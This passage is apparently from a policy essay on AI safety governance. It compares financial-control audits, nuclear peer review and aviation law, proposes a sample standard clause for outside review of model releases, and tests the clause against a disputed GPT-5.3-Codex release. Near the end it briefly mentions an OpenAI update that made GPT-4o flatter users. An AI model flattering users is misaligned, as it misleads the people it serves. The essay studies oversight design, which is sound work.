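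The examination may also make companies fix their weaknesses sooner. In public comments summarized by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, some opponents of a proposal to widen the exemption cited research by Ge, Koester and McVay to argue that exempt companies have less incentive to repair their controls promptly.

The SEC's proposal, made in May 2026, would free the vast majority of public companies from the auditor's examination, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the SEC's estimate that about 81 percent of companies would qualify, though they account for only 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. More than 20 years after the act, Americans are still arguing over which companies should pay for an outside check. An AI standard-setter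 can learn from this record roughly what such a check costs, but much less about how many failures it prevents.

### The argument for a requirement in AI

A company that writes down how its own leaders might fail looks worse than a rival that writes nothing. Requiring every developer to write this down would remove that disadvantage.

A requirement also makes the subject easier to raise inside the company. Without one, a safety officer has to argue that this particular chief executive might ignore evidence, and few people want to say that to their boss. With one, an auditor can check for override without accusing anyone, because the standard requires the same check at every company.

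A dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the company that develops it, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing governance failure. Similarly, a company's managers might spend too little on protecting its investors from false accounts.

The change to existing standards would be fairly small. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. Most of those standards already separate top management, which is accountable for managing risk, from oversight bodies, which are accountable for overseeing how management does so. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that future standards require developers to assess whether their existing safeguards are adequate. A review committee is one of those safeguards, so a standard-setter could require the assessment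 to include it.

### Whether a requirement would work

If every overseer can fail, then whoever oversees the overseer can fail too, and the demand for checks never ends. The IAEA's advisers avoid this by having institutions check one another. The regulator can stop an operator, and the public can press politicians to reform the regulator. Adding layers also becomes less useful once a few independent ones are in place, because they leave few failures for a new layer to catch. But this holds only if the layers are independent, and in Japan, people throughout the system shared the assumption that the nuclear plants were safe. A standard should therefore require checks that differ from the existing ones before it requires more of them.

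Another objection is that the new analysis would become paperwork. This has happened with the material-weakness rules. In January 2019, the law firm Sheppard Mullin reports, the SEC settled charges over alleged control deficiencies with four public companies that had disclosed material weaknesses year after year without fixing them. A standard can reduce this problem by specifying what a checker has to do. The PCAOB ranks evidence about a control from weakest to strongest: asking people about it, watching them perform it, reading the documents, and performing it again oneself. Asking alone is never enough. An AI standard could similarly have a reviewer judge the evidence from a past release without seeing what the committee decided. Some companies would still treat the analysis as a formality, but an outsider could catch them more easily.

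Lawyers will object that no company would record that its leaders may fail, because an opponent could use the record in court. A general entry carries little risk if every developer has to make the same one, but a specific finding, such as "the chief executive overruled the safety officer twice in March," is much riskier. American companies already have to disclose material weaknesses, which can be just as embarrassing. Two-thirds of the companies in GAO's sample did so, but they were already correcting their accounts, so their disclosures are weak evidence that a company would volunteer a problem nobody else had noticed.

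Confidentiality would help. The IAEA's advisers note that some nuclear peer reviews are not completely open, so that reviewers can be candid. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted audit report and giving the full version to the board and, in some cases, regulators. They also propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Part of the objection remains, because a cautious lawyer will still remove the most useful sentences from any document a court might see. A standard should therefore rely more on facts that are hard to soften, such as the date of each test result and the name of the person who approved the release.

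Estimates are hard to check, which is a good reason not to require a precise probability. An executive who had to report one would probably choose a small number, and nobody could prove it wrong. American accounting rules avoid this by requiring only a judgment of whether there is a reasonable possibility of failure, though two competent people could still disagree about that. Accountants also get better feedback than AI developers, since many false accounts are eventually discovered and companies have to correct them, while an inadequately reviewed model may do no visible harm for years. A developer should still make rough estimates for its own use, to decide which safeguard to fund first.

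### Whether it belongs in law, and for which companies

Some critics would leave management standards unchanged and fix the problem through law instead. They are largely right about enforcement. A voluntary standard cannot fine a supervisor or give a regulator the right to see a document, and the 2020 aviation law needed both penalties and compulsory reports. International standards also change slowly. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and AI developers replace their models many times in that period.

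Legislators rarely want to write detailed instructions for a review committee. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress required an examination of financial controls and left the details to the SEC and the PCAOB. For AI, a law could likewise create the duty and a standard could explain how to carry it out. In California, a voluntary clause could already have some legal force, because SB 53 would bind a large developer to the clause if the developer copied it into its framework.

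Small companies have the best cost argument for an exemption, since an extra $219,000 a year could pay for an engineer. But they are not necessarily safer. The auditing standard on fraud applies to companies of every size, according to the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). One person often dominates management in a small company, and the IAASB warns that this makes it easier to override controls, although it does not treat it as a fault in itself.

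The SEC can exempt most companies and still cover most investors' money because the harm from false accounts depends largely on the size of the company. The harm from an AI model depends more on what the model can do, and a developer with 40 employees could have a dangerous one. The IAEA's advisers would adjust their requirements to the hazard of each nuclear facility. An AI standard could do the same. If a developer's models were far below every danger threshold, it would only have to write a short statement each year explaining why it believes this. A small developer with a model near a threshold would have to meet the full requirement. If it could not afford to, it could limit the model's abilities or find a larger partner to review the model.

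### Four ways to write the requirement

The existing rules suggest four designs, which a standard-setter could combine.

| Design | Nearest precedent | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A presumed risk that every company must address | Auditing standard on fraud | Nobody can argue the risk away | Becomes a stock paragraph unless it comes with fixed checks |
| A required analysis of the decision process | INSAG-27, which recommends analysing institutions and the links between them | Finds failures particular to one company | Takes skilled staff, and is hard for outsiders to grade |
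| Outside review of adherence | Auditor's examination of financial controls | Finds skipped steps and reports them to someone else | Misses whatever the framework leaves out |
| Duties on the regulator | Aviation law of 2020 | Does not depend on the company's goodwill | Needs legislation and a capable regulator |

A standard-setter who can require only one of these should choose the presumed risk, together with a few fixed checks by someone outside the launch team. This takes little work, and it applies even to a company whose leaders sincerely believe they would never override a safety decision and so are the least likely to commission an analysis of how they might.

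The required analysis is the most informative of the four and the easiest to do badly. A company could hire a consultant to list 250 risks and then ignore the list. The analysis makes most sense for developers with a model near a danger threshold, who could repeat it whenever they change who approves releases. An assessor could grade it by picking three listed failures and asking what the company did about each one.

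Outside review works best when the framework contains precise promises. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practices as well as with the company's own policies. A company could then no longer pass by promising very little.

Duties on the regulator are the least familiar idea in AI. A legislature could require the Attorney General's office, or whichever body enforces the law, to read a random sample of companies' release records every year and publish how many it had read. New York City's weak enforcement of its law on hiring algorithms suggests why this would help. Legislators would also have to fund staff who can understand the records. They should not give the same body the job of promoting the AI industry, as Japan did when the ministry that housed its nuclear regulator was also told to promote nuclear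 power.

### A sample clause

This clause combines the presumed risk with a check before release and a report to outsiders:

> The developer shall treat a release by its own leaders in breach of this framework as a source of risk for every severe harm the framework covers, however unlikely it considers such a release. Before each release, a reviewer who does not report to the chief executive shall compare the release with the framework as it stood when testing of the model began and list every requirement the developer has not met. Only the board may waive a listed requirement, and it shall do so in writing, with reasons, before the release and for that release alone. Within five business days of the release, the developer shall send the list and the board's reasons to its outside auditor and to the regulator.

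The second paragraph stops a company from rewriting a rule after it has seen a model's results. The third prevents a waiver from quietly carrying over to the next release, as happened with launches before the *Challenger* disaster. The companies that signed the White House agreement are due to have outside auditors soon, so they could send the list to them.

### Testing the clause on GPT-5.3-Codex

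When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it interpreted an unclear sentence in its framework as not requiring certain safeguards for that model. The clause as drafted would not have addressed this, because OpenAI believed it had complied, and a reviewer who accepted its reading would have had no noncompliance to list for the board.

The second paragraph, under which the reviewer lists every requirement that the developer has not met, should add "or has decided does not apply, if a reasonable reader could think that it does." The disputed safeguards would then almost certainly have been on the list, because OpenAI conceded that the requirement's wording was ambiguous.

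The board would have had to consider the question before the launch, and would have seen that the exemption rested on substitute tests of the model's autonomy. The directors might have asked for the safeguards, or accepted the company's reading and let the release go ahead on schedule. The clause cannot determine which reading was correct. But people less involved in the launch would have made the decision, and the auditor and the regulator would have known within a week who they were and what reasons they gave.

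The board might have needed several days to understand the dispute, even though the model has caused no known harm. If the reviewer listed every sentence that somebody could misread, the board would soon stop reading the lists. An auditor should check from time to time whether the listed items were worth the board's attention.

The amended clause would still have missed the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because the framework contained no clear requirement that the reviewer could have listed. An analysis of the decision process might have done better, since it would have covered what happens when testers have doubts but no score to support them.

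The clause also gives companies a reason to put fewer requirements in their frameworks, because a framework with no requirements always produces an empty list. A standard that included the clause would have to set minimum requirements for every framework, starting with which tests a developer must finish before a release and which results would stop the release.
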